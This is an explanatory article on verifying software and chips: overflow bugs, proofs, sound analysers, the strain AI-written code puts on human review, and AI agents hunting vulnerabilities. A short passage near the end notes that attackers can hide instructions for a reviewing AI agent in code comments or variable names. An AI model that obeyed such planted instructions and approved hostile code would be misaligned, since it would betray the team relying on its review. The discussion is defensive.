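# Automated verification of software and hardware as systems grow more complex

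## What it means to verify a system

Verification is the process of checking whether a program or chip does what its makers require. Engineers can read the design, run it on sample inputs, or use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification for every allowed input. Programs now do much of the checking because software and chips have become too large for people to check by reading, and AI systems write a growing share of the code. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022.

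A system's implementation is its source code or circuit description. A specification states precisely what the system must do or must never do. Evidence is whatever gives someone grounds to believe that the implementation meets the specification, such as a reviewer's reading, a log of passed tests, or a proof. An implementation can be correct or incorrect only relative to a specification.

The specification for a function that finds the midpoint of two 32-bit signed integers, a and b, covers every pair with 0 ≤ a ≤ b. It requires the result to equal (a + b)/2, rounded down, where a + b is the exact mathematical sum. The obvious implementation, `(a + b) / 2`, uses the same formula but fails for large values. If a and b are both 1,500,000,000, their sum is 3,000,000,000, which exceeds the largest 32-bit signed integer, 2,147,483,647. Programmers call this an overflow. In a language such as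 Java, the computer keeps the lowest 32 bits of the sum, which represent −1,294,967,296, and then halves that number, so the function returns −647,483,648 as the midpoint of two positive numbers.

### Reading, testing and proving

Sometimes the only safe way to check a program is to read it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a one-line command that erases the user's home directory when run. But a reader has to know what the symbols mean on the machine. The same chapter compares two almost identical factorial programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit number, while the OCaml program returns 458,793,068,007,522,304. The results differ because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and the Haskell program's do not, which a reader can't tell from the program text alone.

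Expert readers missed the midpoint bug in the same way. It was in standard code for binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot hold the value, and repeating. Joshua Bloch (2006) wrote in *Extra, Extra* that he had put the bug into Java's standard library himself, and that it was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The same bug went unnoticed for two decades in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, even though Bentley had proved the program correct and then tested it.

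A test runs the function on one pair and compares the result with the specification. Two 32-bit inputs make 2^64 pairs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. Testing only the pairs that the specification covers would still take about 73 years. Testers therefore sample, and whether they find the bug depends on which pairs they choose. If a tester draws a and b at random from all the non-negative values, about half the pairs overflow, and the bug shows up almost at once. In binary search, however, a and b are positions in an array, and their sum can overflow only if the array has at least roughly a billion elements. Bloch writes that such arrays were inconceivable in the 1980s, when Bentley was writing, but common at Google by 2006.

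A single failing input proves that a program is wrong, but testing can prove that it is right only by covering every possible input. For example, in a quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM, one counterexample was enough to rule out each of the first five versions of the program, but readers had to find an argument to show that the sixth was correct.

The repaired midpoint, `a + (b − a) / 2`, has a short proof that covers every pair in the specification. Since 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the difference b − a lies between 0 and b, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Half the difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and b − a, so adding it to a gives a number between a and b. That number fits in 32 bits because b does, so the addition cannot overflow either. Without overflow, the computer's arithmetic agrees with ordinary arithmetic, in which a + (b − a)/2 equals (a + b)/2. Because a is a whole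 number, rounding before adding it gives the same result as rounding after.

The repaired formula can be wrong when the condition 0 ≤ a ≤ b does not hold. For a = −2,000,000,000 and b = 2,000,000,000, the difference is too large for 32 bits, and the repaired formula returns −2,147,483,648, while the original formula correctly returns 0. Anyone who uses the repair therefore has to show that the program never calls it with values that violate the condition.

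For that, programmers use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step of a system. Binary search keeps two positions, low and high, which mark the ends of the part of the array still being searched. The invariant is that low is at least 0 and high is at most the last position. It holds at the start, when low is 0 and high is the last position. Each round moves either low to just past the midpoint or high to just before it, and both moves preserve the invariant as long as the midpoint lies between low and high. The loop continues only while low ≤ high, so 0 ≤ low ≤ high holds whenever the program reaches the midpoint line, and the argument above applies.

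### What a proof rests on

Bentley proved his program correct, but it crashed in practice because the proof assumed that integers have no upper limit. He described the faulty line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two positions, rounded down, which is true under that assumption. *A Survey of Binary Search* reports that programmers have argued since then over whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type.

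A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice: the checker that accepted the proof, the compiler that translates the code, the runtime (the supporting software that runs alongside the program), the hardware and the stated assumptions. For the midpoint, the base includes the processor's adder and the programming language's rules about overflow. Bloch got those rules wrong in his first repair for C, which added two signed numbers and relied on the sum to wrap around, as it does in Java. He added a correction in February 2008, after Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the 1999 C standard leaves the result of such an addition undefined. Bloch advised testing a program even after proving it correct. In Bentley's program, testing a search near the end of a large enough array would have exposed the false assumption. The C error is harder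 to catch by testing, because a result that the standard leaves undefined may still be correct on the machine that runs the test.

### Sound tools and complete tools

A tool that checks programs can raise a false alarm by reporting an error that cannot happen, or miss a bug by failing to report a real one. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) defines a tool as sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. If the property is freedom from some kind of error, a sound tool misses no bug of that kind. A tool is complete if it declares the property true for every program that has it, so it raises no false alarms. Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve, because a tool that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

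Sound tools usually over-approximate, which means they analyse every execution that could happen and some that could not. Suppose an analyser tracks only the range of each number, and a and b each lie between 0 and about 2.15 billion. For `(a + b) / 2`, it computes that the sum may reach 4.29 billion and correctly warns of an overflow. For the repaired formula, `a + (b - a) / 2`, it computes that b − a lies between −2.15 and 2.15 billion, so half of this lies between −1.07 and 1.07 billion, and adding a may give as much as 3.22 billion. It warns again, but this alarm is false, because a and b − a would both have to take their largest values to reach 3.22 billion, and b would then be 4.29 billion, which is outside its range. An analyser that also tracks the relation between the numbers can accept the repair.

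A 5% false-alarm rate would mean several person-years of manual proof for a program of a few hundred thousand lines, according to *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, which describes the analyser Astrée. Makers of everyday bug finders often accept missed bugs in order to have fewer false alarms. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) explains that developers take reports seriously only if few of them are false, and that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) notes that an analyser with many false alarms is not necessarily sound, so it may still miss bugs. Monniaux adds that incomplete tools can be brittle in practice, since giving them more exact information about a program's inputs sometimes makes a previously successful proof fail.

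### What no tool can do

Better engineering could reduce both kinds of error, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no single method can eliminate both for all programs. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on a program's behaviour ("does it ever divide by zero?") rather than its text ("does it contain a division sign?"). A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program.

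No tool can determine, for every program, whether it ever returns a wrong midpoint. If such a tool existed, it could be used to check whether any program P finishes. We could build a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, returns −1 as the midpoint of 2 and 4. The new program returns a wrong midpoint exactly when P finishes, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

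The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, including the repaired midpoint, but it forces every tool to give something up. According to OPLSS's *Program Analysis* (2023), the notes to summer school lectures by the computer scientist Sukyoung Ryu, an analysis can have only two of three properties: it can be automatic, certain to terminate, or exact. A designer can also restrict a tool to certain programs, as Astrée's designers did. In *Is Static Analysis Successful?*, Cousot (2020) attributes the real successes of provers to lowered ambitions, since proof assistants rely on people and SMT solvers prove less. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, people write proofs and the software checks them. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied.

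Among the main approaches, Ryu's lectures compare static analysis, which examines code without running it, with model checking, which automatically explores all the states a system can reach to test a property.

| Approach | Automatic | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | yes | no | yes |
| Proving with human help | no | yes | within the prover's limits |
| Model checking of a finite model | yes | yes | yes |
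| Model checking of the program itself | yes | yes | no |
| Conservative static analysis | yes | yes | no |
| Bug finding by static analysis | yes | no | no |

Testing counts as complete because a correct program passes every correct test. Fuzzing, which runs a program on a large number of generated inputs and watches for failures, belongs in the same row. The row with three yeses offers a weaker guarantee than it appears to, because the result holds for the finite model, and someone still has to show that the model matches the program.

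### Why size defeats exhaustive checking

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a tool could check every state of the machine, but there are far too many. A state is one assignment of values to all the bits a system stores, so a system with n bits has 2^n states. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits, and each added bit doubles the total.

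Interactions between components increase the number of states even more. An engineer who can check ten components separately, with 100 states each, has 1,000 states to check. If each component can affect the others, the engineer has to check their combinations, of which there are 100^10, or a hundred billion billion. Timing adds more possibilities. Two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, can interleave their steps in about 138 billion orders if each has only 20 steps. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and Bloch considers it impossible, for all practical purposes, to test all the internal states of such concurrent programs. A proof by invariant does not require checking each state individually; the argument about low and high, for example, did not depend on the array's length.

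Real systems are large and getting larger. NVIDIA lists 208 billion transistors for its Blackwell graphics processor and 336 billion for the successor, Rubin, which it announced in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026). Transistor counts somewhat overstate the difficulty of verifying a processor, since much of it repeats the same small circuits.

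For software, the Linux kernel is a convenient measure because anyone can count its lines. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* reports that the source tree held 41,605,120 lines on 1 November 2026, of which 31.4 million were code and the rest comments and blanks. The same counting program had found 39,621,378 lines in Linux 7.0, four versions earlier, according to a Phoronix article reposted by SoylentNews. Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* reports that the kernel doubled from 20 million lines in just under ten years from mid-2015. Leemhuis's total is not comparable with Phoronix's because their counting methods differ. For the same version of the kernel, sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports 40.4 million lines using Phoronix's program and 43.2 million counting every line of every file. More than half of the code is drivers for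 particular devices, and any one machine uses only a fraction of them.

The kernel's rate of change has risen faster than its size. Maintainers accept most new work during a merge window of about two weeks at the start of each version. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* lists 7,620 commits, or recorded changes, in the window for Linux 3.1 in 2011, 12,468 for Linux 7.0 and 19,671 for Linux 7.4, and attributes much of the recent jump to AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, also gives AI as the main reason in the announcement reprinted in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements* (Larabel, 2026). He warns against reading too much into the number of changed lines, because a third of the patch is register definitions for AMD graphics chips.

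## How much code people can review

Most software teams rely on human review to decide whether to accept a change. The author submits the change as a pull request, which contains a title, a description and a diff (a list of the lines added and removed). A reviewer reads the diff, works out what the change should do, and opens other files when the diff alone doesn't show whether it will work. The reviewer comments on anything that looks wrong, and the author replies or edits the code. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main codebase.

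Michael Fagan formalised code review at IBM in 1976. In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus describes Fagan's version as a six-stage process that could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Teams have since moved to a lighter form, in which one or two colleagues read a small change and comment on it when it suits them.

### How fast people read and what they find

The main measurements of how people read code predate AI coding tools, but people probably read no faster today. In 1987 Victor Basili and Richard Selby published a controlled experiment in which 74 programmers looked for faults in small programs by reading the code or by one of two kinds of testing. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed several hundred programs from a training scheme in which developers review their own code and log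 every defect. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer caught more than half of the defects in the code. SmartBear, which sells review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006 and advised reviewers to read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

Everyday review often finds less than this. Monperrus cites a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that reviewers at Microsoft mostly wrote about style, small improvements and the author's intent. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded in 2015 that reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and that they were mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping the code maintainable. McIntosh and colleagues found in 2014 that more thoroughly reviewed software had fewer defects after release, but this may be because disciplined teams both review more and write better code.

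It is unclear whether AI assistance makes human reviewers better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. They found more low-severity issues, but they did not find more high-severity ones or save time. In a survey reported in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% of respondents said that reviews take longer with AI, 24% said that they save time, and 47% saw no change.

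### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether human review keeps pace with AI-assisted coding. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

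He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output after starting to use AI with the same developer's output before, then removed the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. A before-and-after comparison alone would credit AI with everything else that changed at the company, and comparing users with non-users would mislead because early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, a rise of 50%, while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the method credits AI with 1.5/1.1, or a rise of about 36%. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people adopt at different dates. It assumes that adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their coworkers' output. Adopters' output was flat before they started, which supports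 the assumption but can't prove it.

Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. AI's share of the increase is less certain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. He and colleagues estimate that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Two stricter methods give average increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

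The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

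The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first edit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company kept up by merging more of its changes without human review.

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that revert (undo) an earlier change fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because developers would probably have reverted more changes if lenient review had let through much more broken code. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes. Within a week of such a change, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository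 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, and the data show no extra repair work.

A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of patching it. Flat revert rates are therefore no evidence about bugs that nobody has noticed, and little evidence about whether code that works today will be hard to maintain. They are also harder to interpret when fewer people read the code, because fewer people can notice problems. Even at a constant revert rate, more changes mean more failures, and reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it would be 100% if reviewers approved everything.

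### Pull requests written by AI agents

Research on other projects also finds that reviewers are under strain. Studies cited by He and colleagues found that pull requests written by AI agents merged faster than human ones but were accepted less often. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) describes *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort*, a January 2026 study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests. About 28% merged almost instantly, and the agents did well on small, well-defined changes, but they tended to stop responding once a reviewer gave subjective feedback. Osmani also cites a related study in which 38% of rejected agent pull requests failed because reviewers had abandoned them.

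Vendors report much larger effects. Faros AI, which sells into this market, collected telemetry from 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. According to Osmani, Faros found that median review time rose by 441.5%, incidents per pull request by 242.7%, and merges without review by 31.3%. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, counted 10.83 issues per pull request in 320 AI-assisted changes and 6.45 in 150 human ones. Osmani warns that both companies have a stake in the results. The rise in incidents could be consistent with the flat revert rate that He and colleagues found, because a team can fix an incident with a patch instead of a revert.

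### The port of Bun

The translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how much faster code can be written than read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

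Suppose a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, which is optimistic by the standard of the older studies. At that rate of 1,200 lines a day, reading the Zig code once would take about 446 reviewer-days, or about 41 people reading throughout the 11 days. The port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 841 reviewer-days, or 77 people over the same period. At its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so a reviewer would need an hour to read what it wrote in 14 seconds. The same arithmetic applies to chip designs and machine-written proofs.

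Sumner relied mainly on other checks. At least two instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the diff but none of the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that the new code would free a block of memory while another library was still using it. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read a lot of the code himself alongside the original. He merged the port once it passed Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks.

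The port is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and Bun's team has fixed all of them. Most of these regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list as part of the check. Zig runs that check in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so that version of Bun no longer added the file. A reviewer comparing the two lines would find them almost identical, like the two factorial programs in OCaml and Haskell. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Both counts include only bugs found so far.

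### Two flaws that got past reviewers

More reviewers would not solve the whole problem, because a person can read a faulty line and miss the fault. In 2011 a contributor to OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends it back. The new code copied the stated number of bytes without checking how many had arrived. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the other computer's memory, including passwords and secret keys.

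An experienced OpenSSL developer reviewed the change and accepted it at the end of 2011. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, was in released versions for two years before engineers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. The mistake was ordinary, and the repair was little more than a length check. But a diff doesn't show missing code, so the reviewer had to notice that the check was absent. Heartbleed also shows how long a bad change can go undetected. He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 7 or 14 days, and by that measure the heartbeat code would have looked fine.

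Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. Tan then put a backdoor in two versions released in early 2024. It could let an attacker run commands on some servers through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. Tan disguised most of the backdoor's code as binary test files. A script that activated it was in the packages people downloaded but not in the project's public repository, so even someone who read every change in the repository would have missed the script.

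Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and disclosed it on 29 March 2024, before it had reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems. Reviewers usually assume that an author may make mistakes but wants the code to work. That assumption was false here, and the backdoor's author was a maintainer who could also approve changes.

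### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. He claims that AI agents can now serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge, faster and at lower cost. He also regards the usual compromise, in which AI writes the code and a person reviews it, as a dead end. In his view, people can't see subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, while the review queue grows as output rises. He adds that review still takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, while fewer and fewer defects need a human to catch them, so reviewing routine changes already takes more time than it is worth.

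Monperrus would replace human review with independent agents that check every change and give people a structured summary. A person would step in when the agents are unsure, and would still have to approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied mostly handled the extra load by approving code without comment, which fits his account of the compromise well. His evidence that agents find defects as well as people do is weaker. Much of it comes from tests in which agents repair known problems, and he lists a direct comparison with human reviewers as research still to be done.

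Yang and colleagues have done part of that work. They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half. An agent received each change as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and succeeded if one of its top five findings matched the bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, at an average of $2.97 and about ten minutes per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

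Yang and colleagues also write that humans alone catch 50% of these bugs, and that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from the decision to take half the cases from each group, and the 82.1% is that 50% plus the agent's 64.2% of the other half, so neither number measures how good human reviewers are. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and it penalizes false alarms only when they push the real bug out of an agent's top five.

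Agents did worse on 800 further changes from two very large private codebases at one company, where bug detection fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with only 22.8% in the private codebases. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider system. Human reviewers are hardest to replace on such codebases, which are common in industry.

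Critics of Monperrus's proposal often start with accountability. Osmani points out that no one can call a model at 3 a.m. when a system fails. Monperrus replies that automated tests already block faulty releases without a named person answering for each verdict. The comparison is limited, because a person decided what each test should check, while an agent's approval depends on a judgement that nobody specified in advance. Monperrus says that who is responsible when an agent approves a harmful change needs more work.

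The objection about intent is harder to answer. A reviewer has to judge whether a change is worth making as well as whether the code is correct. A person who writes code can explain the reasons for it, but teams usually discard an agent's reasoning once the diff is ready. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". He adds that a model reviews the code it is given and rarely detects a requirement that nobody wrote down. Monperrus proposes settling questions about intent earlier, in design documents and architecture reviews.

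Some developers have already largely stopped reading code. Osmani describes one, Kun Chen, who works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, lets agents carry them out for hours, and runs an automated check before each merge. Osmani doubts that this would work for a team with an old system and many users. He and Monperrus have both given up on people reading every line, but despite the title *The End of Code Review*, both would still have people review the riskiest changes. They disagree mainly about whether people can write down enough of what they want before the code exists.

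Human review also helps a team understand its own system, so that someone knows where to look when it breaks. Monperrus says that agents can explain any file on request, though he concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and need to replace them with mentoring and pair programming (two people writing code together). But the Microsoft researchers he cites, who found that reviewers miss deep bugs, also found that review was valuable mainly because it spread knowledge, so an agent that finds more bugs does not replace the main benefit of those reviews.

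The last objection is that the writing model and the reviewing model may make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents each miss 28.1% of bugs, as the best one did in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and a change goes through only if both approve it. About 7.9% of bugs get past both agents if their misses are independent, but 28.1% do if they miss exactly the same bugs. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and recommends using different models, but he lists the size of the overlap as an open question. Claude both wrote and reviewed the code in the Bun port.

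Osmani reports a trial in which an engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. This suggests the tools look for different things, but some of the flags may have been false alarms, and the trial could not show how many bugs all four tools missed.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous when the author is hostile. An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence. Someone as patient as Jia Tan could also try versions of a change on the same model until it approved one. Running the code depends less on how a model reads it, but the agents that Yang and colleagues tested seldom did so, and the best executed code in only 9.7% of its turns.

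## Automated search for bugs

A fuzzer finds bugs by running a program on generated inputs and detecting failures, so it requires no knowledge of how the program works. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix utilities and crashed at least a quarter of those they tested.

Purely random input rarely gets far into a modern program. An image reader, for example, rejects any file that doesn't begin with the right few bytes, so nearly every random file tests only that first check.

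### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer get past these checks by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. They work in a loop:

1. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, called seeds, and compiles the program with extra instructions that record which branches run.
2. The fuzzer picks a saved input and mutates it, for example by flipping bits, changing a number, or deleting a block.
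3. It runs the program on the result. If the run reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves the new input for further mutation. Otherwise it throws the input away.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer stores the input as a failing test.
5. The fuzzer returns to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

Suppose a program checks a four-byte marker one byte at a time. Random guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to match it. Each correct byte makes the program take a new branch, so a fuzzer with coverage feedback saves that input and mutates it further. If each try puts a random value in one of the four positions, chosen at random, of the latest saved input, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right, and the whole marker takes about 4,096 tries on average.

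Many memory errors don't crash the program. In the Heartbleed flaw, OpenSSL copied whatever lay beyond the message into a normal-looking reply. Testers therefore add a sanitizer, code that checks the program's behaviour as it runs. AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers published in 2012, puts forbidden zones around each block of memory, checks every read and write, and stops the program at the first violation. If a fuzzer changes the stated length of a heartbeat message from 1 to 64,000, the copy runs into a forbidden zone and the sanitizer reports the faulty line. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck rediscovered Heartbleed in about six hours using the fuzzer AFL and AddressSanitizer, with nothing specific to the heartbeat feature.

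A fuzzer finds only the failures that some check detects. A function can return the wrong midpoint of two numbers without violating any memory rule, so the tester has to add a check that the result lies between them.

### Symbolic execution

Coverage feedback doesn't help when the program compares all four bytes of the marker at once, because a partly correct guess doesn't reach a new branch. Symbolic execution handles this case well. It runs the program with symbols in place of input values and keeps a list of the conditions that the input must satisfy to reach the current line. At each branch it follows both sides, adding the condition to one list and its opposite to the other. An SMT solver then checks whether any input satisfies all the conditions in a list and, if so, returns such an input. For the marker, the solver returns the four correct bytes.

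In the heartbeat code, let m be the number of bytes that arrived and n the number that the sender claims. The copy reads past the bytes that arrived if n > m. The original code never compares the two numbers, so the solver can return m = 1 and n = 64,000. The repaired code makes the copy only if n ≤ m. No numbers satisfy both n ≤ m and n > m, so the solver shows that the error can't happen on that path.

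Symbolic execution is limited by the number of paths, which doubles at each independent branch. Ten branches make 1,024 paths, and 30 make about 1.07 billion. At a millisecond per path, 30 branches take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. A branch inside a loop doubles the number again on every pass. Testers therefore limit the number of passes, choose paths likely to reach new code, or call the solver only when a fuzzer gets stuck. The method still finds bugs that fuzzers miss. Microsoft engineers reported in 2012 that their tool SAGE had found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development of Windows 7.

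### Matching patterns in the code

Pattern-based static analysers search source code for known kinds of mistakes. A rule might flag any copy whose length comes from the network and isn't checked first. Coverity's analyser missed Heartbleed because it didn't identify the length as coming from the network. Coverity's engineers then added a rule that treats a number as coming from the network if the program has just rearranged its bytes, because programs often do this to numbers they receive that way.

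Such rules raise false alarms when the number comes from a trusted file, or when the program checks it in a function the tool doesn't connect to the copy. Even a small error rate matters, because most code is correct. If a codebase has 10,000 copies of this kind and 10 are faulty, a rule that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the others produces about 200 false alarms, so roughly 95% of its reports are wrong. Unlike a sound analyser, such a rule also gives no guarantee about the code it doesn't flag.

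### How AI agents search

An AI agent can read the code before deciding what to test. It looks for a place that might fail, forms a hypothesis such as "this length is never checked", writes a test that should trigger the failure, and runs it. If the sanitizer stops the program, the agent has a failing input that anyone can rerun. If not, it revises the hypothesis or drops it.

Anthropic used this approach in an early search that produced more than 500 findings. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic gave Claude a sandboxed virtual machine with standard tools and no specialised instructions. The team focused on memory errors because a sanitizer can confirm them objectively. Claude removed duplicates and ranked its findings before human researchers checked them.

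Google's Big Sleep, an agent from its Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, found a memory error in the database library SQLite in October 2024, before the faulty code reached an official release. Continuous fuzzing had missed the error, and Google's engineers then ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 CPU-hours without finding it. This suggests that reading the code helped, although a better-prepared fuzzer might also have found the error. In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Human experts had checked the reports before Google sent them.

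Agents can also look for errors that no sanitizer detects. One of the flaws that Anthropic's models found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, would have let an attacker forge certificates and pass off a fake website as a bank's. Accepting a forged certificate doesn't violate memory safety, so a test for the flaw must specify that the library should reject the certificate. An agent can infer such requirements from the code and its documentation, but it may get them wrong.

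### The AI Cyber Challenge

After most searches, nobody can tell how many bugs were missed, because the total is unknown. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, avoided this problem by planting flaws in real open-source programs. *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in C and Java code.

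Seven teams took part in the final in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results for all the teams together:

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (63 in total) | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws that nobody had planted | 18 | 11 |

The teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25% in the semifinal, then found 86% and patched 68% in the final a year later. The 43 flaws they patched in the final were 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. All seven systems missed the other nine. The result may not apply to natural bugs, which can be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

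DARPA gives the average cost per task as about $152. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any one success, whether proving a vulnerability, patching it, assessing a bug report, or linking these together, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing a bug. The presentation puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws found. One system working alone might cost less per flaw, because much of the money paid for seven teams to search the same code, but the total excludes the cost of building the systems.

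Fuzzing was still useful in the contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, the top two teams, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, combined it with language models. Theori, in third place, relied mostly on models and spent the least per patched flaw. DARPA then paid the finalists to search important open-source packages, and they had found 83 vulnerabilities there by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

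### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

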